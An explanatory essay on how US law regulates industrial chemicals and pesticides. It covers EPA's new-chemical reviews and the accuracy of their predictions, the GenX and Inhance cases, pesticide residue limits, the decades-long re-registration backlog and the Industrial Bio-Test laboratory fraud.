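# Toxic chemical and pesticide regulation and the problem of testing the riskiest substances first

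## What do the chemical laws cover, and why test before sale?

Two federal statutes govern most of the chemicals sold in the United States outside food, medicines and cosmetics. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals, from solvents and dyes to the raw materials of plastics. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 (FIFRA) covers pesticides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers both. Nobody may sell a pesticide until EPA has registered it. The maker of a new industrial chemical, by contrast, has to send EPA a notice at least 90 days before production starts, and under the 1976 Act could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Chemicals already on the market stayed on sale with no safety review. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager 2021), a history of the Act's testing provisions, puts the number of these existing chemicals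 at roughly 60,000 and the number of new ones at perhaps 1,000 a year.

TSCA broadly defines a "chemical substance" as any organic or inorganic substance of a particular molecular identity, but it excludes pesticides, tobacco, nuclear materials, firearms and ammunition, food and food additives, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. Most of these exclusions depend on what a substance is used for, so one molecule can fall under two laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021) gives the example of bisphenol A. EPA has examined it under TSCA as an ingredient of polycarbonate plastics and epoxy resins, but TSCA does not cover its use in materials that touch food.

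Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act to fill gaps left by earlier laws. In October 1976 White House budget staff reviewed the other laws on toxic substances for President Ford. Their memorandum, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1976/10/11 S3149 Toxic Substances Control Act Authority (1)* (1976), lists seven, covering food and drugs, workplaces, consumer products, pesticides, drinking water, water pollution and solid waste. Their example of a remaining gap was PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, compounds then common in electrical equipment), which no agency could effectively regulate until they had spread far enough to affect the water supply. Ford's signing statement, in the same file, adds that only a few of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce had been tested for long-term effects.

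### Hazard, exposure and risk

TSCA lets EPA restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk" of injury to health or the environment, but the statute does not define the phrase. Risk depends on both hazard, which is the harm a substance can do, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or nature. A very toxic chemical that never leaves a sealed reactor may therefore present little risk, while a mildly toxic one in every kitchen may present a good deal.

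Vinyl chloride, the gas manufacturers use to make PVC plastic, is a well-established hazard, but people's exposure to it is disputed. EPA called it a "known human carcinogen" in the Federal Register (2025). When EPA chose it for a full evaluation, the petrochemical trade group AFPM (2025) objected that plants use and consume vinyl chloride in closed systems, with little chance of exposure. AFPM is an interested party, and measurements may not support its claim. But more evidence about cancer would not answer the objection, because it concerns exposure.

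### The case against waiting for harm

The ordinary way to handle a product with uncertain risks is to sell it, watch for problems, and fix them. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) call this trial and error in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of five risky technologies first published in 1986. They have some respect for the method and argue that it works when mistakes are bearable and people learn of them quickly. Mistakes with chemicals can be too harmful to bear and can take a long time to discover.

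Cancer can appear twenty to thirty years after exposure to a carcinogen. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. A company may sell a product for a generation before anyone notices a pattern of illness, and by then its customers and workers have already been exposed. Some of the damage is also irreversible, and a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to regenerate.

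Meanwhile, an industry grows up around the product. The Senate Commerce Committee gave vinyl chloride as an example in its report on the bill that became TSCA. An industry physician had warned about the chemical in 1974, as Heckman recounted in a 1981 paper. By then, according to the committee's report, which Morone and Woodhouse quote, about 1 percent of gross national product had some tie to the vinyl chloride industry. If the danger had been known earlier, manufacturers could have developed alternatives before PVC became part of everyday life. The committee concluded more generally that acting before anyone makes a chemical leads to the least suffering, the fewest lost jobs and the least wasted capital.

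The dependence has lasted. Companies have reported making or importing between 10 and 20 billion pounds of vinyl chloride a year since 2012, according to the Federal Register. EPA credits worries about vinyl chloride with prompting Congress to write TSCA in the first place, yet the agency designated it a high priority for evaluation only in December 2024. (Creager gives more weight to Kepone, a pesticide that poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory and revived a stalled bill in 1975.)

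The Toxic Substances Control Act grew out of a 1971 report by the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The council wrote that limits on factory discharges generally deal with a problem only after it has become apparent. A 1977 law journal note, *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, quotes the council's conclusion that the country need no longer remain in "a purely reactive posture" toward chemical hazards.

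Industry objected to the cost and delay of testing. C. Boyd Shaffer, speaking for the Manufacturing Chemists Association at Senate hearings in 1971, said that animal tests could cost $200,000 and delay a product by three to four years. Creager recounts that he also warned that excessive testing would end innovation by smaller firms. Congress took this concern into account in the Act's statement of policy, which directs EPA not to "impede unduly" technological innovation (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *1976/10/11 S3149 Toxic Substances Control Act Authority (2)*, 1976).

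Some of the statistics used to support testing were also poor. Estimates that environmental contaminants caused 60 to 90 percent of American cancers had impressed the Senate committee. Morone and Woodhouse, using more careful estimates, attribute 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths to chemicals in workplaces and consumer products and to air and water pollution combined, far less than to tobacco or diet. The argument for testing first still holds at the lower figure, because it rests on the delay before harm appears and on dependence on chemicals already in use, not on a cancer epidemic. But the lower figure does affect how much delay and expense the testing is worth.

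### What trial and error did for pesticides

American farmers used trial and error with pesticides for about a century, which shows how far the method can go. Arsenic-based sprays came into use in the 1860s and 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Early entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchardists quickly did so because they needed the bees.

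People took much longer to correct mistakes when the harm appeared slowly or fell on someone else. A few early tests suggested that arsenic would damage the soil, but crop yields were up and farmers kept spraying. By the 1920s some orchard soils held 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive there.

Pesticide residues on American fruit fell only after an international dispute. Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears in 1919, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world trade. The federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In 1925, a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. The British press took up the story, and the British government threatened to embargo American produce. Shippers cut the arsenic on export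 fruit, and American law gradually adopted the idea of a tolerance, a level of residue that most people could eat every day without falling ill. Fruit for the home market had less residue too, though the farm lobby in Congress kept the permitted levels higher than in Britain.

The pattern repeated with DDT, a more persistent chemical. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to it by 1946, two years after it was introduced there. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) documented hundreds of incidents in which DDT and related insecticides had killed fish and shellfish. The largest incidents each killed more than a million fish.

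Congress revised the law piecemeal too. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 and the Insecticide Act of 1910, the government could seize a product only after it had gone on sale, and then had to prove in court that it exceeded the legal limits. A 1938 law required testing before sale, but only for medicines. In 1947, FIFRA extended this approach to pesticides by requiring manufacturers to register each product and submit toxicity tests. The Department of Agriculture ran the program until EPA took it over. A 1954 amendment let federal agencies ban the use of excessively dangerous pesticides. The Delaney Amendment of 1958 barred from food any additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, however weakly.

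In 1972 Congress shifted more of the burden of proof onto pesticide makers, so that EPA could refuse registration unless the evidence clearly showed that benefits outweighed risks. The same law let EPA restrict the more dangerous products to certified users. It also compensated manufacturers whose pesticides EPA ordered off the market, which reduced their opposition to bans.

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that by the mid-1980s most Americans were safer from pesticides than they had been a generation or two earlier. In 1970, residues of DDT and other persistent pesticides in food had come uncomfortably close to the tolerance limit. By the 1980s, less persistent insecticides were in use, and expected daily intake of one of them, malathion, was below 1 percent of its limit. These comparisons depend on official limits that not everyone accepts, but the direction is fairly clear. Pesticides still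 did substantial harm along the way, some of it perhaps irreversible. They were also easier to monitor than chemicals in general, because they contained only about 600 different chemicals, with fewer than 200 predominating. Nobody could watch 60,000 chemicals that closely.

### Five strategies and a guarded verdict

Morone and Woodhouse began their research expecting to find that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies. They came away thinking that regulators had arrived, without quite planning to, at a sensible set of methods. They describe five:

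- Protect against severe harm. Engineers can put a nuclear reactor inside a containment building. Chemicals are too widely dispersed for that, so protection means screening out the worst of them or limiting their use.
- Err on the side of caution, largely by deciding who has to prove what. The Delaney Amendment is the extreme case, and it proved unworkable. Instruments improved until virtually every food showed traces of some questionable chemical, and regulators rarely applied the rule.
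- Test in advance. By the 1980s toxicologists had quick laboratory screens and could predict some effects from a molecule's structure, but they had adequately tested only about 2,000 chemicals for their ability to cause cancer.
- Set priorities, since there are too many risks to study at once. TSCA created a panel of federal agencies, the Interagency Testing Committee, to name the chemicals most in need of tests.
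- Learn from error, and arrange matters so that errors come to light. After flawed and even fraudulent toxicology studies surfaced, agencies began routine audits of testing laboratories.

The strategies are meant to work together. Regulators begin with conservative precautions, use testing and experience to find out how serious the risk is, and then tighten or relax the precautions. Priorities determine which chemicals get tested, so if the priorities are wrong, the chemicals that most need stricter controls may never get them.

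The two authors' verdict on chemicals was generally favorable. They saw safer pesticides and no general cancer epidemic, and they thought the new premanufacture notices would probably catch many risky chemicals early. But they had four reservations. First, cancers from the chemicals of recent decades had not had time to appear, and industry had produced about ten times as many synthetic chemicals between 1965 and 1985 as in all previous history. Second, priority setting was a breakthrough for government but had achieved little so far. Third, companies could keep so much about their new chemicals confidential that mistakes might go unnoticed. Fourth, Congress and environmentalists had placed considerable, "perhaps excessive", faith in science. A laboratory can measure toxicity, but EPA also has to guess how people will use a new chemical and in what quantities, and uses change.

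Creager, writing 35 years later, is much harsher. She calls the result "institutionalized ignorance" and says toxicity data are still unavailable for most of the 85,000 chemicals she counts on the market. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Morone and Woodhouse were assessing a young program's strategies, partly by the absence of catastrophe, while Creager is assessing what anyone can find out about a given chemical. Her measure is more informative here, because an absence of visible harm is weak evidence of safety when the harm takes decades to appear and hardly anyone has looked for it.

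### Priorities without information

With tens of thousands of untested chemicals, it makes sense to test the most dangerous first. But identifying them requires some data on the toxicity of and exposure to every chemical on the list, and for most of them those data do not exist. Morone and Woodhouse quote a group of professional risk assessors who said that "the collection of such data might itself swamp the system."

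At Shaffer's figure of $200,000 each, animal tests on 60,000 chemicals would have cost roughly $12 billion in 1971 dollars. The conference report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file authorizes $10.1 million for EPA to carry out all of TSCA in its first year, enough for about fifty such tests. Shaffer was arguing against the bill, so his figure may be high. The Act makes manufacturers responsible for producing the data, but EPA still has to decide which tests to demand and then judge the results.

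A cheap initial screen of all chemicals might have eased the problem. By 1975 the bill's supporters were pointing to the Ames test, which uses salmonella bacteria to flag chemicals that cause mutations and so might cause cancer. It was far quicker and cheaper than rodent studies, and Creager argues that it and similar tests had made such a screen feasible. The screen would have been crude, because it would have missed chemicals that cause cancer without causing mutations and taken no account of exposure. Congress did not require such a screen for either old or new chemicals.

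## How is a new industrial chemical reviewed before it is made?

EPA has to judge most new chemicals without toxicity data, because Congress did not require companies to test them. A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. A chemical counts as new if it is not on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of substances in US commerce. EPA began the list with chemicals in commercial production between 1975 and 1979.

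According to EPA's *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA* (updated February 2026), a notice has to contain only four kinds of information: the chemical's identity, including byproducts and impurities; the amount the company plans to make or import for each use; the expected human exposure and releases to the environment; and any test data the company already has. A company that has never tested its chemical can leave the last part empty.

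*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most of the notices companies filed before making a new chemical contained no test data. Only about 15 percent contained health or safety data. Companies had little incentive to do more testing, because some tests take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company often files its notice before it has decided whether to sell the chemical.

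TSCA puts the burden of proof on EPA, so Morone and Woodhouse were wrong to write that manufacturers are "legally required to demonstrate the safety of new chemicals," as the makers of drugs and pesticides are. Since 2016 the agency has had to make a decision on every new-chemical notice, but the company still doesn't have to test anything before filing one.

Under the 1976 Act, EPA could not simply order a company to produce data on a new chemical, but if it had grounds for concern, it could forbid or limit production until the data arrived. In 2016 Congress gave EPA the power to order the tests it needs to review a notice, and made it easier to restrict a chemical in the meantime.

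### From notice to decision

EPA (1993) described its review in a joint report with the European Commission. A group of experts called the Structure Activity Team starts with structure-activity analysis, which means finding similar chemicals that have already been tested and reading the data on them. It may do the same for the substances the body is likely to convert the new chemical into. The team estimates some properties, such as the concentration that would kill fish, with equations based on features of the molecule, and relies on judgement for the rest. EPA may have to predict more than 150 attributes of a single chemical.

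The agency also estimates how much of the chemical will reach workers, the general population and surface water. It starts from the company's figures for production and use, then applies predictions about how the chemical will behave. Workers may inhale a chemical that evaporates easily, for example, so a wrong prediction about evaporation makes the estimate of their exposure wrong too.

EPA staff then bring each case to a meeting called "Focus". They can drop the case, set it aside for a fuller review, or go straight to restrictions if the chemical belongs to a category that EPA knows to be troublesome. By 1993 there were more than 35 such categories. The fuller review includes a literature search, more detailed exposure estimates and a look at other uses that could increase exposure. The final decision is made at a second meeting.

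EPA told GAO that only about 20 percent of notices for new chemicals went through the full review. EPA screened out the others because it predicted low toxicity or expected little exposure or release.

The outcomes are as follows:

- Clearance. The company can start production. It has to tell EPA within 30 days of starting, and EPA then adds the chemical to the Inventory.
- Restriction by order. EPA and the company negotiate a consent order, which allows production under conditions such as workplace protections while the company develops more data.
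- Testing. The company may test the chemical before making it. Alternatively, a consent order may require tests once production reaches a certain volume, which EPA sets at the point where it expects profits to cover the cost.
- Withdrawal. The company takes back its notice, sometimes after EPA has said that it plans to impose controls.
- Prohibition. If the company refuses to withdraw, negotiate or provide information, EPA can move to ban production.

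Before the 2016 reform, EPA could issue an order only if it lacked enough information for a reasoned evaluation and also found either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that production would be substantial, with substantial exposure or release. In 1993 EPA considered the finding on production and exposure only for chemicals with an expected volume of at least 100,000 kilograms a year. A company planning to make less than that could therefore avoid testing unless EPA had concerns about the molecule itself. Since 2016 EPA has been able to issue an order based on a lack of information alone.

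While the old rule was still in force, Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, illustrated its effect with EPA's order on a carbon nanotube whose maker had submitted no test data. EPA wrote that it could not determine the effects on human health, and it required a test because there was evidence that certain other nanotubes act like asbestos. It had no test data on environmental effects either, but it expected no significant effects and asked for no tests. Denison says EPA staff told him this reasoning was not unusual. One order and some conversations don't establish how common it was, but it followed from the legal standard of the time. If EPA needed evidence of possible harm before it could require tests, a chemical about which nobody knew anything could look safer than one similar to a chemical suspected of causing harm.

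### Exemptions for low volumes and polymers

EPA had little staff time to review each notice. In 1984 it received about 1,250 notices and had the equivalent of 125 professional staff, which allowed just over one work month per notice.

In May 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association asked EPA to exempt three groups from the full notice: chemicals made in small amounts, polymers with very large molecules, and intermediates that never leave the factory. EPA granted most of the request. Manufacturers of exempt chemicals still had to notify the agency, but with less paperwork. They could start manufacturing at any time if they filed at least 14 days before marketing. In 1995 EPA raised the low-volume limit to 10,000 kilograms a year and stopped requiring advance notice for qualifying polymers.

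The exemptions help the industry, but they also help EPA set priorities, because it can spend the time it saves on a low-risk polymer on something more dangerous. Morone and Woodhouse called the policy a sensible trial and thought only experience could show whether it worked.

The case for polymers seems stronger to me than the case for low volumes, in one respect: it concerns the chemicals themselves.

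Very large molecules generally cannot pass through skin or the gut wall, so scientists consider them relatively nontoxic. Producing little of a chemical limits exposure, but its hazard remains unknown, and even a small amount can do harm if the chemical is very toxic or persistent.

### Few rejections, and three explanations

The number of notices rose from 38 in 1979, the program's first year, to 1,281 in 1983 and then leveled off. Only about three in ten of the chemicals had gone into commercial production by the mid-1980s. EPA staff explained that companies filed early, as a stage of research, so that the review would not delay them if they decided to sell. Much of EPA's work therefore went into chemicals that nobody was making. The share that went into production was higher by 2005, when GAO counted about 20,000 of more than 40,000 reviewed substances on the Inventory.

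EPA reviewed 18 notices in detail in 1981 and 50 in 1982, which Morone and Woodhouse estimated was between 3 and about 6 percent of the total. It rejected fewer than 0.4 percent outright. Morone and Woodhouse offered three possible explanations. Companies may have held back their riskier chemicals because they expected EPA to refuse them. Earlier estimates that 5 to 20 percent of new chemicals would be dangerous may have been too high. Or EPA may have been letting some dangerous chemicals through.

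GAO's later figures give some support to the idea that companies held back. By 2005 companies had submitted 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500, or about 11 percent. Companies had withdrawn their notices for over 1,600 chemicals, and EPA had issued orders on over 1,200. EPA had used its strongest power, which applies to chemicals that *will* present an unreasonable risk, on only four. All four were ingredients of metalworking fluids. In 1984 EPA prohibited users from adding nitrites to them because the mixture forms a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

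The outright rejection rate thus greatly understates EPA's influence. But not every withdrawal removed a dangerous chemical. An EPA official told GAO that companies sometimes withdrew because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of testing. None of these figures measure how many harmful chemicals EPA cleared, which would require comparing EPA's predictions with actual tests.

### How accurate are the predictions?

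EPA and the European Commission made that comparison in their 1993 report. European law required companies to submit a basic set of test results before selling more than one tonne a year of a new chemical, so European regulators had data that EPA lacked. They asked companies for permission to share it, and 107 agreed. After removing those that EPA already knew about, the researchers had 144 chemicals left.

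In autumn 1991 the Commission sent EPA each chemical's name, physical form, melting point and, where available, its use. EPA made its predictions as it would for an ordinary notice and handed them over in March 1992. Only then did it receive the test results. EPA reported the following rates of agreement:

| Property or effect | Agreement with test results |
|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (damage to genes) | 94% |
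| Biodegradability | 93% |
| Short-term health effects, including irritation | 78–88% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82% |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | 71% |
| Solubility in water | 68% |
| Vapor pressure (tendency to evaporate) | 63% |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water | about 60% |
| Systemic toxicity (general harm from repeated doses) | 57% |

A prediction within a factor of ten counted as agreement for the physical properties and the tests on fish and water fleas. The 94 percent figure for mutagenicity is also generous. EPA's predictions initially disagreed with the European tests for 21 of the 144 chemicals, which is 85 percent agreement. The higher figure appears to count 12 of those 21 predictions as correct because the tests may have missed real effects.

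Systemic toxicity matters most because EPA's reviews concentrate on long-term harm. EPA underestimated it for 30 percent of the chemicals and overestimated it for 14 percent. Most of the underestimates were small; EPA typically predicted "low" concern when the test supported "low-moderate". Even so, EPA concluded that it should consider requiring a repeated-dose test when it expected moderate or higher exposure.

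EPA's predictions can also match most test results and still miss many of the dangerous chemicals. Its predictions of whether chemicals cause allergic skin reactions agreed with the tests for 117 of 140 chemicals, or 84 percent, but it missed 19 of the 28 that European regulators had classified as skin sensitizers. Predicting that none of the 140 were sensitizers would have been right 80 percent of the time. EPA also failed to flag six chemicals that corrode skin, and it predicted low toxicity for 18 of the 21 chemicals that European regulators had classified as harmful or toxic when swallowed.

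These results are somewhat unfair to EPA, which did not routinely predict skin allergy, irritation or short-term poisoning. The sample also contained more pesticides and drugs, and fewer polymers, than EPA reviewers usually saw. EPA flagged 66 chemicals for possible effects that the European tests did not cover, such as cancer and harm to a developing fetus, so the study could not show whether those warnings were right.

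EPA officials later told GAO that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical. In the joint study, this was true for toxicity to fish, but for systemic toxicity the models were more likely to miss a dangerous chemical. The study therefore shows that the initial screen misses some toxic chemicals, which may partly explain the low rejection rate. It did not examine exposure, so it does not show how many of those chemicals went on to harm anyone.

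### Confidentiality

Outsiders can rarely check EPA's reviews, because TSCA lets companies claim information in a notice as confidential. In the mid-1980s, about half of notices contained at least one such claim, and some companies claimed everything about the chemical as confidential. By 2005, about 95 percent of notices contained such a claim.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping a new formula from their competitors, but a 1992 EPA study found extensive problems with inappropriate confidentiality claims. The agency lacked the staff to contest many of them. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those, which suggests that more challenges would have succeeded.

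Secrecy also made the predictions harder to improve. In 2005 EPA could not share confidential data with foreign governments working on similar models. State regulators generally could not see the data either. When Illinois gained access for a study, its officials found toxicity information useful for planning emergency responses at chemical plants.

### GenX

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals. Denison listed highly fluorinated compounds among those for which structure-activity methods worked badly or did not exist. Yet EPA identified the danger of GenX, a PFAS, reasonably well, and the chemical still ended up in drinking water.

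DuPont sent EPA two notices in 2008 for the GenX chemicals, which it wanted to use to make fluoropolymers such as Teflon. The GenX chemicals were to replace PFOA, an older PFAS that the company was phasing out. EPA was concerned about their resemblance to PFOA and thought they might persist in the environment and be toxic to people and wildlife. In January 2009 it issued a consent order that allowed production but required further toxicity tests. DuPont also had to capture, destroy or recycle 99 percent of the chemicals in its waste streams and air emissions.

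Researchers later found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, downstream of the company's plant near Fayetteville. In 2016 a team that included Detlef Knappe of North Carolina State University reported average levels above 600 parts per trillion in river water that supplied Wilmington. Most residents learned of the contamination in June 2017 from the local newspaper.

Chemours, which had taken over the plant from DuPont, said the GenX in the river came from a different process. That process had been producing the chemical as a byproduct since about 1980, and the company argued that the 2009 order did not cover it. EPA had reviewed GenX as a product DuPont planned to sell, while the plant was already releasing the same molecule as waste. Better toxicity predictions would not have extended the review to that waste.

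### Changed uses and the Inhance ruling

EPA usually reviews a new chemical once, using the company's forecasts of how much it will make and how the chemical will be used. Once production begins, the company can make more than it forecast or find new uses without sending another notice. Because the chemical is now on the Inventory, other companies can make it too, and a consent order binds only the company that signed it.

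EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which requires anyone who wants to start certain uses of a chemical to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. In 2003, for instance, EPA required a notice for any use of one benzenesulfonic acid salt other than the use described in the original notice. The notice gives EPA another chance to review the chemical, but EPA must take a separate step to restrict it further. EPA also has to write each rule before the use begins, and Denison estimated that it had done so for about 7 percent of new chemicals.

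A dispute over plastic containers tested how broadly these rules apply. Inhance Technologies has treated containers with fluorine by the same process since 1983. In 2020 EPA issued a significant new use rule for certain long-chain PFAS. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the rule did not mention the fluorination industry, and EPA learned only afterward that Inhance's process created some of these chemicals. In March 2022 EPA told the company it was violating the rule.

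In December 2023 EPA issued two orders to Inhance. One prohibited the company from producing three PFAS, and the other required it to stop making six more and not to restart without further testing (Jenner & Block, *Earth Week 2024, Round Two*, 2024). Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it and challenged them in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

EPA argued that a use is "new" if the agency did not previously know about it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?*. This argument has some merit, since EPA cannot review a use that nobody has reported. But Inhance had not known that its process created these PFAS either, so it had no reason to report them while EPA was writing the rule. In March 2024 the court struck down both orders. Judge Cory Wilson's opinion (2024) held that a forty-year-old process is not new "in any pertinent sense of the word". One of the three judges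 agreed only with the result.

Under the ruling, EPA can use a significant new use rule to stop a company from starting a new use of a chemical, but not to shut down an old use that the agency overlooked. EPA can still regulate Inhance's process under section 6 of TSCA, which covers existing chemicals. Goldberg Segalla's *Fifth Circuit Tells EPA 40-Year-Old Fluorination Process Isn't New* reports that Inhance conceded this. Section 6 is slower and requires EPA to weigh the costs of a restriction against its benefits.

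## How is a pesticide approved, and does requiring tests first avoid a backlog?

EPA starts its review of a pesticide with test results that the company pays for. farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication on farm policy, describes the approval process as a system of testing, risk assessment, registration and labeling. Pesticides still have a large backlog, which suggests that missing data is not the only reason EPA fell behind on industrial chemicals. The backlog consists mostly of products that EPA or its predecessor approved long ago under weaker standards, and it has outlasted a series of deadlines set by Congress.

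### What a company has to submit

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide for food crops may have to supply more than 100 studies. In some, laboratories give animals a single large dose. In others, they feed rats and mice small doses for most of their lives to look for cancer, or follow pregnant animals and their young. Chemists measure how much pesticide remains on the harvested crop and how long it lasts in soil and water. Other studies cover its effects on fish, birds and bees.

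According to industry surveys, bringing a new active ingredient (the chemical that kills the pest) to market costs about $300 million over more than ten years. Much of that is spent on discovery, failed candidates and field trials, but the safety studies alone cost tens of millions of dollars.

Companies can ask EPA to waive a study they consider unnecessary. The law requires EPA to answer during an initial screening of 45 or 90 days. According to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026), the agency generally misses that deadline because the scientific arguments for a waiver are often complicated.

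### Risks, benefits and the label

FIFRA requires EPA to register a pesticide if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" when people use it as directed. EPA decides what is "unreasonable" by weighing economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. A weedkiller that harms some wild plants can therefore be registered if farmers gain enough from it.

EPA controls pesticides mostly through their labels. Mondaq's *EPA MyPeST Deadline For Bilingual Translation Compliance Reporting Due July 31, 2026* lists the label sections, which include first-aid instructions, protective equipment requirements, environmental hazards, and rules for storage and disposal. Labels also name the crops and the maximum dose. Using a pesticide against its label breaks federal law. This lets EPA approve quite dangerous products, on the assumption that farmworkers will wear the respirator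 and stay out of the field for the stated number of hours. If they don't, EPA's estimate of the risk is too low.

EPA rarely refuses a pesticide application outright, just as it rarely refuses a new industrial chemical. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it completed 1,731 fee-carrying applications and denied none. Companies withdrew 106, and EPA closed another 18 without granting them because studies were missing or deficient or because the company had not resolved a concern about risk. Many applications only change a label or copy an existing product, so these figures are weak evidence of how new active ingredients fare. EPA finished about 65 percent of the applications after the legal deadline. Requiring tests first has not prevented a backlog, because EPA staff still have to review the studies.

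### From a rat to a residue limit

Food residues must meet a separate, stricter standard under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a pesticide can pass the FIFRA test and still lose its food uses. EPA may set a tolerance for residue on a food only if there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, according to the statute as quoted in National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026). Benefits to farmers play virtually no role in this decision, according to National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Comment on Draft Settlement Agreement Resolving Unreasonable Delay Claim* (2026).

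The calculation starts with the highest dose that caused no harmful effect in the most relevant animal study. Suppose that dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. EPA normally divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 mg per kg per day

This is the acceptable daily intake, which EPA now calls a reference dose. In 1993 a National Research Council committee warned that children eat more food for their weight than adults do, and that their developing organs may be more vulnerable. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added another factor of 10 to protect infants and children, which lowers the limit to 0.005 mg per kg per day.

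The limit for a 12-kilogram toddler would then be 0.06 mg a day. If she eats 100 grams of apple with a residue of 0.5 parts per million, she gets 0.05 mg, or 83 percent of her limit. Without the children's factor, that amount would be about 8 percent of her limit. EPA also has to count her exposure from other food, drinking water and any use of the pesticide around the house, and add in other pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

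The tolerance comes from field trials, which show how much residue to expect when a farmer applies the maximum the label allows. EPA then checks whether diets containing those residues stay within the safe dose. If they don't, the company may have to drop some crops from the label or lower the application rate.

The 1996 law lets EPA replace the tenfold children's factor with a smaller one if reliable data show that children would still be safe, and EPA has often done so. The tenfold factor is meant partly to cover gaps in the data, so removing it makes more sense when the company has tested young animals properly than when nobody has run the study that would detect the relevant harm.

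### Thirty-six years of re-registration

The stricter 1972 law applied to pesticides already on sale as well as to new ones. Congress gave EPA four years to re-register tens of thousands of products, many of which had few or no long-term studies. EPA missed the deadline, then missed it again after Congress extended it by a year.

In 1978 Congress dropped the deadline and let EPA reassess the 600 or so active ingredients rather than individual products. But in 1986 congressional auditors found that EPA had not finished reassessing any of them.

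Congress tried again in 1988, with a timetable of about nine years and fees to pay for the work. This time companies had to act first, by saying whether they would support each ingredient, identifying the missing studies and committing to supply them. More than a third of the cases dropped out, largely because no company thought the chemical was worth the expense. EPA did not have to prove that any of these products was dangerous. It had no comparable way to remove old industrial chemicals from the market, because their makers did not owe it any studies.

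EPA issued the last re-registration decisions in 2008, about ten years late and 36 years after the original order. Part of the delay came from the 1996 law, which changed the safety standard for food while the work was under way and required EPA to reassess more than 9,000 tolerances.

### Sale before all the data are in

Because re-registration was slow, a company with a close copy of an old pesticide had to meet the modern data requirements while the original stayed on sale without meeting them. Congress responded in 1978 by creating conditional registration, which lets EPA approve such a copy, or a new use for an existing product, while some of the studies are still outstanding.

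EPA can do the same for a new active ingredient if the company has not had time to generate the data, provided that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. This case is more questionable because EPA has to decide that a chemical is safe enough for a few years without a study it considers necessary for a full decision.

EPA conditionally registered the insecticide clothianidin in 2003 and asked for a field study of its long-term effects on honeybees. The agency received the study several years later and at first accepted it, but in 2010 its own scientists judged it inadequate. By then, farmers across the Midwest were planting seed coated with clothianidin. In 2020 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned EPA to revoke the food tolerances for clothianidin and four related insecticides. According to National Law Review,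 a settlement proposed in August 2026 would give the agency until April 30, 2027, to answer the petition.

GAO criticized EPA in 2013 for failing to track whether companies had met the conditions of their registrations. EPA now keeps a public spreadsheet of every new pesticide it has conditionally registered since October 1999, with the date each study was due and the date it arrived. The agency can cancel a product if its maker doesn't submit the required studies, but this gets harder once growers depend on the product.

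### Industrial Bio-Test

Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. In the 1970s one of the largest laboratories was Industrial Bio-Test, in Northbrook, Illinois, which by common estimates did more than a third of the country's toxicology testing. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, examined one of its rat studies and found that the results were not believable. Investigators later found that staff had invented measurements and replaced dead animals with live ones. The laboratory's records used "TBD" for rats that were "too badly decomposed" to examine.

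EPA and Canadian regulators then spent years checking the studies behind registered pesticides. They found that about three-quarters of some 800 important studies were invalid. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials of fraud.

EPA left most of the affected products on the market while the manufacturers repeated the studies. Banning them all at once would have disrupted farming, and an invalid study doesn't show that a chemical is harmful. But for several years people ate residues of pesticides whose main evidence of safety was invalid. The replacement studies also added to the re-registration workload.

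The government responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which the Food and Drug Administration issued in 1978 and EPA issued for pesticides in 1983. A laboratory must write down its plan before it begins, put one scientist in charge, keep the raw data and specimens, and maintain a quality-assurance unit separate from the people doing the experiment. Government inspectors can visit and compare the final report with the original records.

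These rules make it much harder to fabricate test data, but they do less to prevent honest studies that are badly designed or too small to detect the effect in question. The manufacturer also still hires the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. The government could instead commission the tests and bill the company, which would remove the conflict but give EPA another large program to run.

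### The 15-year review and the 2026 deadline

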